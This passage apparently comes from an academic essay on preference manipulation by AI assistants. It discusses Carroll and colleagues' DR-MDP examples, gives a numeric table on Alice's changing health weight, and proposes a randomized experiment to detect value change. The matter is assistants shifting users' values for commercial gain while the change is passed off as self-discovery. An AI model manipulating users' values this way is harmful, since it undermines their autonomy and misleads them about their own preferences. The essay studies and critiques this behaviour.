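A designer who uses a DR-MDP may count a real discovery, such as the tasting, as the same kind of influence as a lie. The opposite error is to call a real change of values a discovery, which makes the change look harmless. In Carroll and colleagues' story, Alice ends up truly satisfied with her unhealthy meals. The company behind the assistant could say it helped her find out how little she had ever cared about her health, and she might sincerely agree.

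Suppose Alice's weight on health was really 8 before she used the assistant and is really 4 now, and that she estimated it correctly both times. Whether her self-knowledge seems to have improved depends on which weight we compare her estimates with:

| Weight used as the standard | Error in her estimate before | Error in her estimate now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Her present weight (4) | 4 | 0 |
| Her earlier weight (8) | 0 | 4 |
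| Her actual weight at each time | 0 | 0 |

The assistant changed what Alice values, and she made no mistake either before or after the change. Judged by her present weight, though, she seems to have made a large mistake that the assistant corrected. A developer whose model has fixed values can't conclude that her values changed. If the true weight never changes but her estimate of it does, she must have been wrong at least once, and the developer will prefer to say that she was wrong at the start.

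Carroll and colleagues consider a similar defence of nudging Diana, the tired woman on the couch, on the grounds that her energized state better represents her "higher self". Many people will find this plausible, but Bob could say the same about himself after his conversion, since people who come to believe in a conspiracy often feel that they have woken up. A strong feeling of having found one's true self is therefore weak evidence of having found it.

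An experiment could expose the excuse for a group of users. Suppose a company randomly gives half of them an assistant that earns money from burgers and the other half one that earns money from salads. Random assignment means that the two groups should, on average, care about health equally at the start. After six months, the burger group reports putting an average weight of 4 on health and the salad group 9, and both say they have always felt this way. The two groups can't both be right, so at least one assistant has changed its users' values or misled them about what they value. The assistants' incentives suggest that the burger assistant pushed the reported weight down, the salad assistant pushed it up, or both.

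To judge Alice's own case, someone would need a record of what she wanted before she first used the assistant, and usually only the company could have collected one. If the company claims that she discovered her values but has no such record, it seems fair to treat the assistant as the cause of the change.
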